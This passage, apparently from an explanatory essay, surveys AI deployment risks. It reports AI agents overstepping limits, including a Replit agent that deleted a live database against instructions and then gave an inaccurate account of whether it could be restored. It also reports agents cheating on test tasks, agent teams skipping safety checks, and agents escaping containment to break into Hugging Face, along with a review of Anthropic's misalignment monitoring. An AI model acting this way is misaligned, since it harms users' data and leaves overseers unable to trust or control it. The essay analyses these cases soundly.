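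- A chatbot that New York City had set up to advise businesses wrongly told employers in 2024 that they could take a share of their workers' tips. The city kept it online with a stronger warning.
- In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it to change nothing, and then wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. Replit apologised and separated its test databases from live ones.
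- In December 2025 some of Amazon's cloud customers lost a cost-tracking service for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent make the change responsible. Amazon blamed human error in setting the agent's permissions.

Such stories can't show how often agents fail, because newspapers rarely report the jobs that go well. Cheap precautions, such as a separate test database, tighter permissions or a lawyer's review of the chatbot's answers, would probably have prevented most of the damage. Steamboat owners likewise put off buying simple pumps and gauges for years. The Canadian case shows liability working as it should, because the passenger could tell who had misled him and the airline could pay. But he recovered only a few hundred dollars, which is hardly enough to make a large company more careful.

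### Agents that cheat and teams that do not check

A business that wants to be careful also has to choose a reliable model. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a tracker of how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 test scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
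| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These are safety tests, so the rates do not show how often agents cheat at ordinary office work. One Google model's rate was nearly eight times another's, so a customer can't judge a model by its maker. Google's Flash models are its cheaper line, so a firm that chooses mainly by price could end up with an agent that cheats far more often. The firm may not find out, because work that only looks finished can pass a quick check. But OpenAI, which critics accuse of the worst safety culture, built the model that cheated least. Commercial pressure can improve this kind of safety, since customers do not want to pay for fake results.

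Companies increasingly use teams of agents, which can act less safely than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that on software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists also see in groups of people. Agents in a team checked less, and more often ignored a problem or passed it on.

Adding more agents does not make up for this if each one checks much less. Suppose a single agent checks 90% of the risky steps in a job. In a team of three, each agent checks only 40% of them because it treats checking as somebody else's task. If they choose which steps to check independently, all three miss a step with probability

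0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%

so the team checks about 78% of the steps, fewer than the single agent. And if the three are copies of one model, they will probably overlook many of the same steps, which makes the result worse.

In the experiments, putting one agent in charge of safety reliably helped, as did having the coordinating agent write down the safety requirements for all the agents. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. Both of the remedies that worked cost little, but a business has to know about the problem before it can use them.

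### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think fears of reckless deployment are exaggerated. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the world, but over decades and through ordinary businesses that have to make it work.

They begin by distinguishing three stages: inventing a method, creating useful products, and spreading those products. Test scores measure the first stage and can rise very quickly. The later stages move only as fast as people and organisations change their habits, as happened with electric motors.

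AI is adopted most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. Many systems that make important decisions about people still use simple, decades-old statistical methods because users need to understand and test them. Buyers also learn to be careful from failures like one that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A widely used program meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when independent researchers studied it in a hospital.

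They also think firms have selfish reasons to keep AI under control, because an agent that makes unpredictable errors is bad for business. They therefore expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. Engineers already know many ways to control powerful systems, such as limiting what each part can change, monitoring it, and building in a way to shut it down.

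Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that firms sometimes race to the bottom. They say this happened in industries such as steamboats, mining and meatpacking because owners could pass the costs of accidents on to others. They argue that the race ended in each case once regulation made firms bear those costs. They see the success of Waymo and the failure of Cruise as evidence that the market can also reward safety, with some help from regulators. They exclude military AI from their argument.

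Finally, they oppose most attempts to restrict who can build advanced AI, because they think such limits would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society dependent on a few points of failure. They would rather help society withstand accidents and attacks, for instance by strengthening computer security and training regulators in each industry.

Employment has changed slowly since ChatGPT's release, which supports their view of diffusion. The failures at Replit and Amazon also look like ordinary engineering mistakes with ordinary remedies.

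But the sepsis program can support the opposite conclusion, since hospitals bought it and relied on it before anyone outside the company had tested it properly. Narayanan and Kapoor propose regulation as the remedy for races, and most AI labour still has no regulation of its own. The White House accord is voluntary. Amodei wants audits and incident reports, which are the kind of rules that ended earlier races. On that point he is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than the titles of their work suggest, although they would reject his speed limits.

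The argument about slow diffusion is weakest for AI developers themselves, because they use new models in their own research before hospitals or insurers adopt them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not part of any product. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly answer that better containment would have stopped the agents and that the damage was small. But OpenAI failed to contain them even though it knew more about how to do so than almost any of its customers do.

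### Why the risk was still low

In its second risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models (goals or behaviour their makers did not intend) as low, up from "very low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, adds that the company had discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

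METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. It also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic kept out of the published version.

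This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that present systems are a manageable danger, but gives much less support to the idea that developers' own care keeps them safe. Unlike a safeguard, which can stay in place, protection that comes from a model's weakness disappears as the model gets stronger. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 twenty days after METR published its judgement, which applied to the situation in July 2026.
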